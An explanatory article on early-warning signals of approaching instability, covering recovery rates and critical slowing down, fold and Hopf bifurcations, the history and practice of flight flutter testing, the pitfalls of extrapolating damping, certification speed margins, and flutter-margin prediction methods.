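# Early-warning signals of approaching instability: falling damping and critical slowing down

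## Stability, damping and recovery

An early-warning signal is a measurement that changes early enough for someone to act before a system crosses a threshold. A stable system returns to its resting state after a small push, but it returns more slowly as it approaches many kinds of threshold. The most widely used signals are based on this slowing. Flight-test engineers rely on it when they watch how quickly an aircraft's vibrations die away at successively higher airspeeds. Ecologists and climate scientists look for it in lakes, fish stocks and ocean currents, where the threshold is a tipping point beyond which the system shifts to a very different state.

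Training can change an AI system's dispositions (how it tends to behave across many situations), such as honesty or compliance. Some of these changes may be sharp, and it is an open question whether a comparable measurement could warn of them in advance.

### How fast a disturbance dies away

In the simplest stable system, a single quantity x measures the distance from rest, and the system moves back at a speed proportional to that distance:

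dx/dt = −λx

The solution is x(t) = x(0)e^(−λt), an exponential decay with recovery rate λ. If λ is 0.5 per day, a disturbance halves in 1.4 days; if λ is 0.05 per day, halving takes 14 days. At λ = 0 a disturbance does not decay, and when λ is negative even the smallest displacement grows.

Wings, bridges and car suspensions usually swing to and fro on the way back to rest. Their simplest equation is the damped oscillator,

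x'' + 2ζωx' + ω²x = 0

where x' is velocity and x'' is acceleration. The last term is the pull of a spring, and ω is the frequency, in radians per second, at which the spring alone would make the system swing. The middle term drains energy from the motion. Its strength depends on ζ, the damping ratio, which has no units. For ζ between 0 and 1 the solution is

x(t) = A e^(−ζωt) cos(ω_d t − φ), with ω_d = ω√(1 − ζ²)

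where A and φ depend on the initial push. The cosine describes the swinging and the exponential describes how the swings shrink. Set beside e^(−λt), the exponential shows that ζω is the same quantity as λ: the rate at which a disturbance dies away. Stability ends when it reaches zero.

Damping is easiest to picture as the amplitude lost from one swing to the next. The course notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *18.03 Differential Equations* (2010) define the logarithmic decrement as the natural logarithm of the ratio of successive peaks, and show that it equals 2πζ/√(1 − ζ²), where ζ is the damping ratio. At ζ = 0.05 the decrement is 0.315, so each swing keeps about 73% of the previous amplitude. At ζ = 0.01 each swing keeps about 94%. After ten swings, 4% of the initial amplitude remains at ζ = 0.05, compared with 53% at ζ = 0.01. At ζ = −0.01 each swing is about 6% larger than the last.

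The damping ratio ζ measures how much a vibration decays per swing, whereas the recovery rate measures how much it decays per unit of time. A structure can have many modes, which are patterns of vibration with their own frequency and damping, and modes with the same damping ratio can recover at different rates. With ζ = 0.05, the amplitude halves in 0.44 seconds for a mode that swings five times a second and in 2.2 seconds for one that swings once a second. For any mode that keeps oscillating, both measures still reach zero together.

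Mathematicians describe each of these ways of returning to rest with an eigenvalue. Its real part is a growth rate, which is negative when disturbances decay, and its imaginary part is a frequency. The oscillator has the pair −ζω ± iω_d. Hobden, Ritchie and Ashwin (2026) explain in *Early warnings of critical transitions through vector autoregression* that a resting state is stable if every eigenvalue has a negative real part. One mode that loses its damping is therefore enough to destabilise an aircraft whose other modes are all well damped, and the slowest recovery rate is the one that matters.

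### Control parameters, noise and bifurcations

The control parameter is the condition that moves a system towards its threshold, such as airspeed for a wing, nutrient load for a lake or the harvest rate for a fish stock. For the theory to apply, Thompson and Sieber (2010) explain in *Climate tipping as a noisy bifurcation*, the parameter must drift much more slowly than the system recovers in its weakest direction, and recovery in every other direction must be much faster still. The system then stays close to the resting state for current conditions. Very near the threshold this assumption fails, because recovery becomes slower than the drift.

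A bifurcation is a value of the control parameter at which the number or stability of a system's states changes. Real systems are also subject to noise, which consists of small, irregular disturbances such as gusts, weather, or chance births and deaths. Noise is useful to an observer because it disturbs the system without anyone having to do so deliberately. It can also knock the system out of its state before the control parameter reaches the bifurcation.

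Hobden and colleagues show that when a single parameter varies, a typical system's resting state can lose stability in only two ways, which the oscillator roughly illustrates. If the spring weakens to nothing, no force restores the resting position. A single real eigenvalue reaches zero, usually producing a fold bifurcation. If the spring holds but the damping vanishes, the system still swings back but no longer loses energy. The real part of a pair of complex eigenvalues then reaches zero while their frequency stays nonzero, which is a Hopf bifurcation.

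### A fold: the overharvested population

At a fold, a stable state meets an unstable one and both vanish, so the system has to go elsewhere. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, illustrate this with a model of a harvested population:

dX/dt = X(1 − X/K) − cX²/(X² + 1)

Here X is population density, K is the density the habitat can support and c is the maximum harvest rate. The first term is natural growth and the second is the catch. With K = 10, solving the equation for its higher stable state gives the following values, in the model's units.

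| Harvest rate c | Resting density | Recovery rate λ | Time for a small disturbance to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8.89 | 0.78 | 0.9 |
| 2.0 | 7.32 | 0.47 | 1.5 |
| 2.5 | 5.84 | 0.19 | 3.6 |
| 2.6 | 5.00 | 0.038 | 18 |

Between the first row and the last, density falls by less than half, but the recovery rate falls twentyfold. The decline of the recovery rate towards zero is called critical slowing down.

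At c = 2.6 the model has a second stable state at a density of 0.44, with an unstable state at 4.56 between the two. A population above 4.56 returns to 5.00, while one below it settles at 0.44. A bad year that kills a tenth of the animals is therefore enough to cause a collapse, even though the harvest rate is still below its critical value of about 2.604. At that value the upper stable state and the unstable state merge and disappear, and the population collapses even without a bad year. Returning to c = 2.6 does not reverse the collapse. The population recovers only when the harvest rate falls below about 1.79, where the low state disappears. This dependence on history, called hysteresis, is a large part of why folds worry ecologists.

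### A Hopf bifurcation: flutter

At a Hopf bifurcation, a steady state becomes unstable and the system begins to oscillate. The clearest engineering example is flutter, in which a vibrating wing or tail draws energy from the air flowing past it. In the textbook model, a wing can bend and twist, and both motions die away at moderate airspeed. The flutter speed is the airspeed at which the damping of some mode reaches zero, and above it vibrations grow.

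Film from a 1966 NASA flight test shows negative damping in the tailplane of a Piper Twin Comanche. *Modeling Nonlinear Dynamics from Videos* (2024) tracked one corner of the tailplane in the film and fitted an equation to its motion. Small vibrations grew at a rate of 0.48 per second and oscillated at 15.9 radians per second, which gives a damping ratio of about −0.03. Each swing was roughly a fifth larger than the one before. In the fitted equation, the growth eventually stops and the oscillation settles at a constant size.

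Such levelling off is typical of a supercritical Hopf bifurcation, where the new oscillation starts small and grows as the parameter passes the threshold. In a subcritical Hopf bifurcation, a hard enough push will start a large oscillation even before the parameter reaches the threshold. The same researchers studied this with a towed bicycle wheel on a treadmill. At one fixed speed, the wheel ran straight again after a small push, but according to their model, a swing of more than about 10 degrees would lead to a sustained shimmy.

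Thompson and Sieber class the supercritical Hopf bifurcation as "safe" and the fold as "dangerous", and Hobden and colleagues also class the subcritical Hopf bifurcation as dangerous. The words refer only to whether the system jumps to a distant state, and even an oscillation of limited size can break a tailplane. Damping falls before both kinds of Hopf bifurcation, so an engineer cannot tell from the fall alone how violently the oscillation will begin. Flutter can be of either kind. *RG-Based Local Hopf Reduction and Slow-Manifold Reconstruction for Nonlinear Aeroelastic Systems* (2026) describes a model with two flutter mechanisms, one dominated by bending and the other by the control surface, and whether the onset tends to be gentle or abrupt depends on the mechanism.

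Flutter is usually a Hopf bifurcation, whereas most work on ecological and climate tipping points assumes a fold. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues, 2026) includes lakes, coral reefs and the boundary between savanna and forest among the standard examples. The type of bifurcation is less certain in these fields than in aeronautics. Thompson and Sieber reproduce a 2008 list of nine parts of the climate system that human activity might tip. Its compilers named a fold for only one, the Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries warm water north. They judged the Greenland ice sheet to have a bifurcation of an unspecified type, called most of the others possible cases, and thought that the dieback of northern forests probably involved no bifurcation. Even for the Atlantic circulation, the type depends on the model, since Hobden and colleagues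 point to a simple five-box model that shows Hopf instabilities.

### Where the idea came from

Engineers and ecologists arrived at the same quantity separately. Early aviators tested for flutter by simply flying an aircraft to its maximum speed. According to Kehoe's *A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing* (1995), von Schlippe carried out the first formal test in Germany in 1935. He shook the aircraft at its resonant frequencies while flying it at progressively higher speeds, and plotted the size of the response. A weakly damped structure responds more strongly to the same shaking, so a steepening curve suggested that flutter was near. German testers had some success with the method until a Junkers Ju 90 fluttered and crashed during flight tests in 1938.

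Physicists first used critical slowing down to describe materials close to a critical temperature. In *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026) credit Wissel with extending the idea in 1984 to systems approaching a bifurcation. In *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*, Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024) date the first climate studies that used slowing as a warning to around 2004, with ecological studies following soon after. Scheffer and colleagues argued in a 2009 review that the same symptoms might appear in ecosystems, the climate and financial markets, and in the brain before an epileptic seizure.

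Engineering and ecological research on these signals came together in *Forecasting a class of bifurcations* (2011), in which the mechanical engineers Lim and Epureanu drew on the ecologists' work and tested a forecasting method on a vibrating aluminium beam. *Warning Signal for Limit Cycle Flutter of 2D Airfoil with Pitch Nonlinearity* (2013) applied critical slowing down to flutter, citing Wissel and Scheffer.

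### What a falling recovery rate can establish

Discussions of early warning often conflate three claims. The first is that a system has become less stable. The second is that the system would cross a threshold and leave its present state if the same change continued. The third, and most ambitious, is that the threshold lies at a particular value, such as a given airspeed or harvest rate.

A reliable fall in the recovery rate shows only that the system has become less stable to small disturbances. A car with worn shock absorbers has a lower damping ratio and bounces for longer after every bump. But further wear will not make the bouncing grow by itself, because the suspension has no source of energy comparable to the airstream around a wing. Concluding that a threshold exists requires further evidence, such as a known mechanism or experience with similar systems. Slowing alone is not enough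 because, as Scheffer and colleagues note, it also occurs, less markedly, near thresholds where the system changes quickly but without a jump. Dakos and colleagues also report that warning signals accompany smoother transitions.

Locating the threshold is harder still. In the harvesting model, a straight line through the recovery rates at c = 1 and c = 2 reaches zero at about 3.5, but the population collapses at 2.604. The line overestimates the threshold because, close to a fold, the recovery rate falls roughly with the square root of the remaining distance, so most of the drop comes late. The threshold is easier to locate for Hopf bifurcations. Lim and Epureanu treat the recovery rate for small disturbances as directly proportional to the distance from the critical value, in which case measurements at two settings are enough to find where the line crosses zero.

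Falling damping does not always give early warning of flutter in aircraft. Kehoe warns that damping trends measured below the flutter speed cannot be accurately extrapolated to higher airspeeds, and that an aircraft can go from stable to unstable within a few knots.

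## How flight tests track damping towards flutter speed

A wing in flight can bend up and down and can twist nose-up and nose-down. Twisting changes the angle at which the wing meets the air, and therefore the lift. If both motions have the same frequency and the wing twists nose-up while rising and nose-down while falling, the change in lift always pushes the wing in the direction it is already moving, so the wing takes energy from the airstream on every swing. If the twist peaks at the top of the stroke instead, the lift adds energy as the wing rises from its middle position and removes the same amount as it falls back. In the simplest model, the energy gained per swing is πLh sin φ, where L is the amplitude of the varying lift, h is the amplitude of the bending and φ is the angle by which the twist runs ahead of the bending. At low airspeed, bending and twisting have separate frequencies.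 As airspeed rises, aerodynamic forces draw these frequencies together and couple the motions. Flutter begins when the energy gained per swing exceeds the energy lost to damping.

### The test procedure

Flutter testing starts on the ground. *Aircraft Flight Flutter Testing at the NASA Ames-Dryden Flight Research Facility* (Kehoe, 1988) describes how engineers there first model the aircraft's mass and stiffness on a computer, calculate the frequency and shape of each important mode, and use these to predict which modes could flutter. They then weigh the aircraft, shake it to check the calculated modes, and sometimes test a scaled model in a wind tunnel. If the aircraft has powered controls, they also check that the flight control system will not add energy to a vibration.

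Next they choose the test speeds. Aerodynamic forces depend on dynamic pressure, which is half the air's density times the square of the speed. Engineers therefore usually work in equivalent airspeed, the speed at sea level that would give the same dynamic pressure. Mach number, the ratio of the aircraft's speed to the speed of sound, also matters. When turbulence supplies the disturbance, Dryden's crews begin at the highest altitude, where dynamic pressure is lowest, and work up in speed before repeating the tests lower down. Some test points are too fast for level flight, so the crews dive and take data within about 1,000 feet of the chosen altitude. A steeper dive leaves less time in that band, and the crews usually keep dives to 30 degrees or less.

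At each test point, the crew disturbs the structure. In a sweep, an exciter runs through a range of frequencies. In a dwell, it stays at one frequency, usually for three to five seconds, and if it then stops abruptly, the engineers can watch the vibration die away. Kehoe's 1995 history compares the main ways of disturbing the structure.

| Excitation | How it works | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
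| Stick and pedal raps | The pilot jerks a control surface | Quick; needs no equipment | Hard to repeat; little effect above about 10 Hz |
| Thrusters, or "bonkers" | Small rockets fire for 18–26 milliseconds | Light; fast enough for a dive | One shot each; narrow frequency range |
| Oscillating control surfaces | Electronic signals drive the aircraft's own actuators | Adds almost no hardware | Actuators respond poorly at high frequencies |
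| Vanes | A small aerofoil oscillates at the tip of a wing or tail | Repeatable; good at low frequencies | Adds weight and disturbs the airflow |
| Inertia shakers | A weight rotates or oscillates inside the structure | Good at high frequencies | Weak at low frequencies; often heavy |
| Turbulence | Natural gusts shake the whole aircraft | Free; reaches every surface | Often too weak; needs long recordings |

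Accelerometers and strain gauges measure the response, and a radio link carries their signals to a ground station. Engineers often add the signals from the two wingtips to isolate motion in which the wings move together, and subtract them to isolate motion in which the wings move in opposite directions. This helps separate modes with similar frequencies.

After a rap or an abrupt stop, engineers can calculate the damping ratio from the logarithmic decrement of the decaying vibration. Turbulence shakes the aircraft continuously, so it leaves no clean decay to measure. Dryden's engineers recorded about a minute of response at 100 samples a second and cut it into blocks of 1,024 samples. They calculated a power spectrum for each block, which shows how much of the vibration occurs at each frequency, and averaged the spectra. They then isolated one mode's peak, smoothed it and measured its width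 at half its maximum power. A lightly damped mode responds strongly only over a narrow band of frequencies, so a narrow peak means low damping. The width divided by the peak frequency is the structural damping coefficient g, which for light damping is twice the damping ratio. For example, a peak at 8 Hz that is 0.4 Hz wide gives a g of 0.05 and a damping ratio of 0.025.

In 1988 this calculation took about 30 seconds for each sensor channel, and the engineers usually analysed the two most informative channels while the aircraft was still flying. They plotted frequency and damping against airspeed, and the test director cleared the pilot to go faster only if both the values and the trends were satisfactory. Engineers can also check these trends against the pre-flight analysis. If a mode loses damping sooner than the analysis predicted, they cannot rely on the predicted flutter speed until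 they have found the error.

The riskiest moment comes after clearance, as the aircraft accelerates to the next test point. Kehoe notes that engineers have no damping estimates during this phase and rely on experience and live traces of the vibration. They look for a smooth, regular oscillation emerging from the noise, and for bending and twisting frequencies moving closer together.

These tests take a lot of flying. The basic F-14 fighter needed 489 sweeps and the Gulfstream III business jet 177. Kim (2026), in *Prediction of Critical Aeroelastic Damping Using Dynamic Eigen Decomposition of Sensor Measurements*, writes that the aircraft industry still typically extrapolates damping in certification tests, and calls the process time-consuming and expensive.

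### How the methods developed, and where they failed

Von Schlippe's original method tracked the size of the response rather than the damping. At resonance, the response to a steady shake is inversely proportional to the damping ratio. Halving the ratio from 0.06 to 0.03 doubles the response, and so does halving it again to 0.015, so most of the increase comes when damping is already low. American engineers tried the method on a Cessna AT-8 in November 1941, and Kehoe judges from the plotted data that they escaped destructive flutter "by the narrowest of margins".

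Early tests also suffered from poor equipment. According to Kehoe, inadequate excitation and recording probably caused the 1938 Junkers Ju 90 crash. In 1930s tests of another Junkers aircraft, a thin wire from the rudder worked a recorder in the observer's seat. In the 1940s, engineers recorded vibrations on photographic paper, which they had to develop before they could see the result. Radio links became common in the 1950s, so the flutter engineer could stay on the ground, and test teams increasingly analysed the data from each speed before clearing the next. From the 1970s onwards, digital computers could estimate damping within seconds.

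Better computing could not make up for a weak disturbance. In one test in the 1950s, a crew checked a vertical stabiliser with rudder raps, then with thrusters. The thrusters set off flutter at a speed five knots below one at which the raps had caused no trouble. Kehoe takes this as proof that an aircraft can fly beyond its flutter speed without the pilot's raps setting off flutter. The raps may barely have moved the critical mode, or the oscillation may have needed a hard push to start, as it does near a subcritical Hopf bifurcation.

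A similar failure occurred in 1986. The Transavia PL12, a small Australian aircraft, completed its flutter tests without incident, but on a later flight in rough weather its rudder and tail boom began to oscillate violently. The tests had covered the right speeds, but their only excitation came from raps and turbulence, which had not shaken the aircraft hard enough.

Engineers on the B-58 bomber programme found that they needed a disturbance at least three to four times as strong as turbulence provided. On the F-16XL, a modified fighter, light-to-moderate turbulence excited only the 8 Hz mode well, whereas a vane on the wing excited all the structural modes. Many modern aircraft have nevertheless completed their flutter tests using turbulence alone. Kehoe advises making sure that the critical mode is responding throughout the speed range.

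### Extrapolating to the flutter speed

Suppose a test team measures damping ratios of 0.06 at 300 knots, 0.05 at 350 knots and 0.035 at 400 knots. Over the first interval, damping falls by 0.0002 per knot. At that rate, it would reach zero after another 250 knots, which puts flutter at 600 knots. Over the second interval, damping falls by 0.0003 per knot. At that rate, it would reach zero after another 117 knots, which puts flutter at about 517 knots, 83 knots below the first prediction.

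The second line may also overestimate the flutter speed, because it is straight and the decline in damping may keep steepening. A parabola through all three points reaches zero at about 481 knots. Three points cannot show whether the parabola or the straight line is right. The next test may not settle it either, because at 425 knots the line predicts a damping ratio of 0.028 and the parabola 0.026, a difference that ordinary measurement error could easily hide.

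Scatter in the damping measurements has a large effect on the estimated flutter speed. If each of the last two measurements could be wrong by 0.005 in either direction, the straight line through them could reach zero anywhere between 460 and 800 knots. The slope depends on the difference between two similar numbers, so a modest error in each can cause a large error in the slope.

Errors of this size are easy to make with turbulence data. A minute of recording contains only five complete blocks of 1,024 samples, so even after averaging, the random error at each point of the spectrum is about 45% of its value. Each block lasts 10.24 seconds, so neighbouring points in the spectrum are about 0.1 Hz apart. A 3 Hz mode with a damping ratio of 0.02 produces a peak only 0.12 Hz wide, and the engineer must judge its width from very few points. Noise in the radio link and overlapping modes add to the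 uncertainty.

Some of the errors are systematic. Kehoe reports that weak excitation tends to make damping look lower than it is. In the F-16XL tests, for example, turbulence consistently gave lower damping estimates than the vane. This error is on the safe side for any single reading, but it can distort a trend if the excitation changes from one speed to the next. Short recordings make damping look higher because they blur a narrow peak.

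Test teams limit the harm by extrapolating only as far as the next test point. In the example, the line through the first two measurements predicts a damping ratio of 0.04 at 400 knots, compared with a measured 0.035. That error is tolerable over one step, even though the same line is off by more than 80 knots in predicting the flutter speed. Kehoe considers even this practice questionable because real trends can curve.

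Extrapolating damping along a straight line does sometimes predict the flutter speed well. One F-16 configuration, carrying missiles, bombs and external fuel tanks, develops a vibration that stays limited in size, so a pilot could safely fly it to zero damping. A line through the earlier measurements came close to the speed at which the instability began. In tests of a KC-135 tanker fitted with winglets, engineers watched two modes at 2.6 and 3.0 Hz couple and lose damping until it was no longer safe to continue. Kehoe attributes the adequate warning mainly to the gradual decline in damping. Neither case shows that the method would work if damping fell abruptly.

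### Explosive flutter

In explosive flutter, damping stays healthy, or even rises, until just before onset and then collapses within a few knots. A simplified model of two coupled modes shows how this can happen. Suppose that both modes, taken separately, have the same recovery rate d, and that their frequencies lie 2Δ apart. The airflow couples them with a strength κ that grows with dynamic pressure. For weak coupling of the kind that produces flutter, the eigenvalues are

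−d + i(ω ± √(Δ² − κ²))

where ω is the average frequency. While κ is smaller than Δ, the square root is a real number. It affects only the frequencies, which draw together as the coupling strengthens, and both modes still recover at rate d. Once κ exceeds Δ, the frequencies have merged and the square root becomes imaginary. One mode then recovers at the rate d + √(κ² − Δ²) and the other at d − √(κ² − Δ²). A square root rises very steeply from zero, so the second recovery rate plunges.

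The table uses illustrative values: d = 0.6 per second, Δ = 3 radians per second, and a coupling that grows with the square of airspeed and equals Δ at 450 knots.

| Airspeed (knots) | Gap between the two frequencies (Hz) | Slower recovery rate (per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| 400 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| 440 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| 450 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 452 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 454.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 460 | 0 | −0.31 |

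An engineer who plotted only damping would see a flat line up to 450 knots and then have less than five knots in which to notice the change. The vibration doubles every 2.2 seconds at 460 knots and about every second at 470 knots. On a real wing, the air also resists the bending motion more strongly as speed increases, so d can rise and the damping plot can appear to improve as flutter approaches.

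This is still a Hopf bifurcation, and the recovery rate still crosses zero in a nearly straight line. But the straight part spans only a few knots, so measurements 50 knots apart would miss it. The frequencies of the bending and twisting modes give much earlier warning, which is why Dryden's engineers watched both modes on the same live display. It is also the reason for predictors such as the flutter margin, which combines the frequencies and damping of both modes.

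Kehoe cites a 1975 warning, based on wind-tunnel work, that the techniques of the time might fail to predict explosive flutter. Writing twenty years after that warning, he still doubted that engineers could predict a sudden change between test points accurately enough or soon enough to avoid flutter.

### The certification margin

Regulators require a speed margin rather than relying on extrapolated damping alone. The US rule for airliners and other large aeroplanes, *Aeroelastic stability requirements* in the Code of Federal Regulations, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) amended in August 2024, starts from the design dive speed, V<sub>D</sub>, a speed well above normal cruise that the manufacturer uses in designing the structure. In normal conditions, the aircraft must be free of flutter throughout the range of speeds and altitudes defined by V<sub>D</sub> and its Mach-number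 equivalent, and for a further 15% in equivalent airspeed. If V<sub>D</sub> is 400 knots, the manufacturer must show that there is no flutter up to 460 knots, where dynamic pressure is 32% higher because it depends on the square of speed. For aircraft with a design dive speed below the speed of sound, the extended range may stop at Mach 1.

The rule requires flight tests only up to the demonstrated dive speed, which is no higher than V<sub>D</sub>, so nobody has to fly at 460 knots. Those tests must show "a proper margin of damping" and no large, rapid loss of damping as the aircraft approaches the demonstrated dive speed. For the remaining 15%, the manufacturer relies mainly on calculations checked against ground, wind-tunnel and flight tests. The 15% margin allows for errors in those calculations and is not a measured distance to flutter.

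The FAA's *Aeroelastic Stability Substantiation of Transport Category Airplanes* (2024), the guidance that accompanies the rule, describes one acceptable calculation, in which every significant mode should be stable up to V<sub>D</sub> even without the structure's own damping. Between V<sub>D</sub> and 1.15 V<sub>D</sub>, engineers may count a structural damping coefficient of 0.03, equivalent to a damping ratio of 0.015. The FAA deliberately sets no minimum damping for flight tests. It asks test teams to look for a clear trend in damping with speed and, if they cannot find one, to fly enough extra points to be confident that nothing is deteriorating.

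The earlier example shows why regulators would not want the margin to rest on a fitted line. With the first flutter estimate of 600 knots, a 15% margin would allow a V<sub>D</sub> of up to 522 knots. Later measurements put flutter at 517 knots, so an aircraft certified on the first estimate could flutter within its design speed range. With the parabola's estimate of 481 knots, the highest acceptable V<sub>D</sub> would be 418 knots.

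The size of the margin is partly a matter of convention. The FAA traces it to a factor of 1.2 on airspeed, which US regulators introduced in the mid-1940s based on Army research. For smaller aeroplanes, *Aeroelasticity* (2016), also in the Code of Federal Regulations, gives no percentage and requires that they be free from flutter at speeds "sufficiently beyond" the design range. For large aircraft, the full 15% beyond V<sub>D</sub> applies only when everything is working. Manufacturers must also consider ice, badly distributed fuel and hydraulic failures, but over a smaller range of speeds.

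### What makes the method workable

Flight testing depends on five conditions, the first of which is a known control parameter. Engineers know that airspeed, together with altitude, moves the aircraft towards flutter, and they can measure it precisely. By the 1980s, NASA pilots had a cockpit display that showed how far they were from the intended altitude and Mach number. But a flutter speed applies only to a particular configuration. A different load under the wings can change it, and the team then has to test again.

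Engineers must also be able to approach the threshold in small, repeatable steps. If a dive yields too little data, the pilot can climb and fly it again. Repetition reduces scatter, and with smaller steps engineers extrapolate less far, so a curved trend causes less error. In explosive flutter, however, no practical step may be small enough if the team measures only damping.

The third condition is deliberate excitation. The team decides when to disturb the aircraft, how hard and at what frequency, and can check that the critical mode has responded. The Transavia was not disturbed adequately in its test, so the absence of flutter looked like evidence of stability.

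The fourth is a physical model, which engineers use to decide which modes to watch and to estimate where trouble should begin. It is also their reason for expecting falling damping to end in flutter. Because the model predicts frequencies as well as damping, it can reveal a dangerous coupling while the damping still looks adequate.

Finally, the pilot can slow down. The KC-135 team stopped when damping became too low, and a vibration that has just begun to grow will usually die away at a lower speed. Slowing down helps less when the vibration grows explosively, because the structure may break before the aircraft has slowed. After a subcritical Hopf bifurcation, the pilot may also have to slow to well below the original flutter speed before a large oscillation stops.

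## Methods that predict flutter from safer speeds, and how they scored

Damping is hard to extrapolate because it can stay level, or even rise, until shortly before flutter. Since the 1960s, engineers have looked for quantities that decline more steadily and reach zero at the flutter speed. They have also tried to avoid extrapolation by using flight data to correct a computer model. In 2001, NASA flew a small test wing until flutter destroyed it, so engineers could compare the predictions of five methods with a known flutter speed.

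### The flutter margin

Zimmerman and Weissenburger proposed the flutter margin in 1964. It combines the frequencies and recovery rates of the two modes that take part in flutter. For a wing with two modes, any free vibration is a sum of terms of the form e^(st), where s is a solution of the characteristic equation

s⁴ + A₃s³ + A₂s² + A₁s + A₀ = 0

The coefficients depend on the wing's mass, stiffness and damping, and on the airflow. The four solutions are the eigenvalues −λ₁ ± iω₁ and −λ₂ ± iω₂, where λ is a mode's recovery rate and ω is its frequency in radians per second.

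At flutter, one mode oscillates without growing or decaying, so s = iω for some frequency ω. Substituting this into the equation and separating the real and imaginary parts gives

ω² = A₁/A₃ and ω⁴ − A₂ω² + A₀ = 0

Both conditions hold only if the following quantity, the flutter margin, is zero:

F = A₂(A₁/A₃) − (A₁/A₃)² − A₀

The same expression appears in Routh's stability test, a nineteenth-century way of checking from the coefficients alone whether every disturbance dies away. F is positive while the wing is stable. Engineers measure eigenvalues rather than coefficients, so they need F in terms of frequencies and recovery rates:

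F = λ₁λ₂/(λ₁ + λ₂)² × [(ω₂ − ω₁)² + (λ₁ + λ₂)²] × [(ω₂ + ω₁)² + (λ₁ + λ₂)²]

Bennett (1982), in *Application of Zimmerman Flutter-Margin Criterion to a Wind-Tunnel Model*, gives a longer but equivalent version.

The fraction at the front reaches zero when either mode loses its damping. The bracketed term shrinks as the two frequencies get closer. In the earlier model of explosive flutter, both modes have the same recovery rate until their frequencies merge, so the fraction stays at a quarter while the bracketed term shrinks. After the merger, the bracketed term stays constant and the fraction drops sharply. Their product declines smoothly before and after the merger, even though the damping changes abruptly.

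Theory also implies that F is roughly quadratic in dynamic pressure, whereas it gives no such simple curve for damping. Aerodynamic forces grow in proportion to dynamic pressure, so A₂ is roughly a linear function of it. If all the damping comes from the air, its overall strength cancels out of the ratio A₁/A₃, which is then roughly linear too. F combines the product of these two terms, the square of one of them and A₀, which itself contains the square of dynamic pressure. Bennett notes that this result assumes a simple description of the airflow and no damping in the structure itself.

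The model of explosive flutter can serve as a worked example. With an average frequency of 30 radians per second, it gives these values:

| Airspeed (knots) | Frequencies (Hz) | Recovery rate of each mode (per second) | Flutter margin F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 4.35 and 5.20 | 0.60 | 27,307 |
| 350 | 4.39 and 5.15 | 0.60 | 21,848 |
| 400 | 4.48 and 5.07 | 0.60 | 13,474 |

The recovery rates do not show that flutter is approaching, but a parabola through the three values of F, plotted against dynamic pressure, reaches zero at 454 knots, the speed at which the model flutters. A straight line through the last two values reaches zero at 469 knots.

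The parabola fits perfectly because the coupling in this model is exactly proportional to dynamic pressure. With real data, the prediction can be very sensitive to measurement errors. If an engineer reads the higher frequency at 400 knots as 5.12 Hz instead of 5.07 Hz, F at that speed becomes about 15,800 and the parabola reaches zero at 517 knots, which is 63 knots too high. That 0.05 Hz error is only half the spacing between neighbouring points in the spectra that Dryden's engineers calculated from turbulence.

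Bennett applied the method to a model wing at NASA's Langley Research Center. The wing's first two modes had frequencies of 5.2 and 19.2 Hz. In the wind-tunnel tests, engineers held the Mach number at 0.6 or 0.9 and raised the density of the gas until the wing fluttered. In calculations for Mach 0.6, the damping curve bent, then crossed zero at a dynamic pressure between 130 and 155 pounds per square foot. F followed a nearly straight line except at very low pressures.

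The experimental evidence was more limited because nobody had measured the damping of the higher mode. Bennett therefore combined measurements of the lower mode with calculated values for the higher one. At Mach 0.9, the values of F predicted the flutter point more accurately than the measured damping did, but below 80 pounds per square foot they were too scattered to give any prediction.

Bennett also tested a shortcut that ignores damping and uses only the gap between the frequencies. At Mach 0.9 the wing fluttered while its frequencies were still well apart, and the shortcut overestimated the flutter dynamic pressure by 30%. This is about 14% in equivalent airspeed, nearly all of the 15% certification margin. The full formula therefore needs good damping measurements for both modes, which are often hard to get because one mode usually becomes heavily damped as flutter approaches. Bennett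 suggests this is why few engineers had used the method since 1964. The method can also fail when more than two modes take part in the flutter.

### Envelopes, turbulence and worst-case models

The envelope function does not require engineers to separate the modes. After a sharp push, the sensor signal y(t) oscillates inside a shrinking outline, or envelope. Engineers calculate the envelope as

env(t) = √(y(t)² + y_H(t)²)

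where y_H is the signal's Hilbert transform, a copy in which every frequency is shifted by a quarter of a cycle. For a cosine wave the copy is a sine wave, so the two squares add up to the square of the amplitude.

Engineers then find the average time within a window of fixed length T, weighting each moment by the height of the envelope. This average is early if the vibration dies away quickly, and T/2 if it does not die away at all. The shape parameter S is 1 divided by the average time, so it equals 2/T at flutter. They fit S with a quadratic function of airspeed and find the airspeed at which the curve reaches 2/T. With a four-second window, S is 1.08 per second for a recovery rate of 1 per second, 0.60 for a rate of 0.25, and 0.50 at flutter.

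S is therefore another measure of damping. It avoids the difficult step of estimating each mode's damping ratio, but if the damping shows no trend, S is unlikely to show one either. The size and shape of the push can also affect the envelope.

The autoregressive moving-average (ARMA) method models each sensor reading of the response to turbulence as a weighted sum of the previous few readings and recent random inputs. Engineers choose the weights that best reproduce the recording. For two modes, the weights on past readings yield two conjugate pairs of complex numbers, z₁ and z₁*, and z₂ and z₂*. Each number has a magnitude of e^(−λΔt), where λ is the mode's recovery rate and Δt is the time between readings. The magnitude reaches 1 at flutter. At 100 readings a second, a mode that recovers at 0.6 per second already has a magnitude of 0.994, so small errors in estimating the magnitude matter.

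The stability measure comes from Jury's test, which does for sampled data what Routh's does for continuous motion:

F_z = |1 − z₁z₂|² |1 − z₁z₂*|² (1 − |z₁|²)(1 − |z₂|²) / (1 − |z₁|²|z₂|²)²

When the readings are close together, F_z is approximately the flutter margin F multiplied by a constant, so engineers also fit it with a quadratic in dynamic pressure. The method needs no shaker, but it fails if turbulence does not excite both modes.

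The flutterometer (Lind and Brenner, 2000, *Flutterometer*) starts with a computer model of the aircraft and treats its stiffness, damping and other properties as ranges rather than exact values. At each test point, the software compares the measured response with the model's prediction and widens the ranges until they can account for the measurement. It then finds the lowest speed at which any model within those ranges would flutter, using the structured singular value, μ, which measures how small a combination of errors would make the model unstable.

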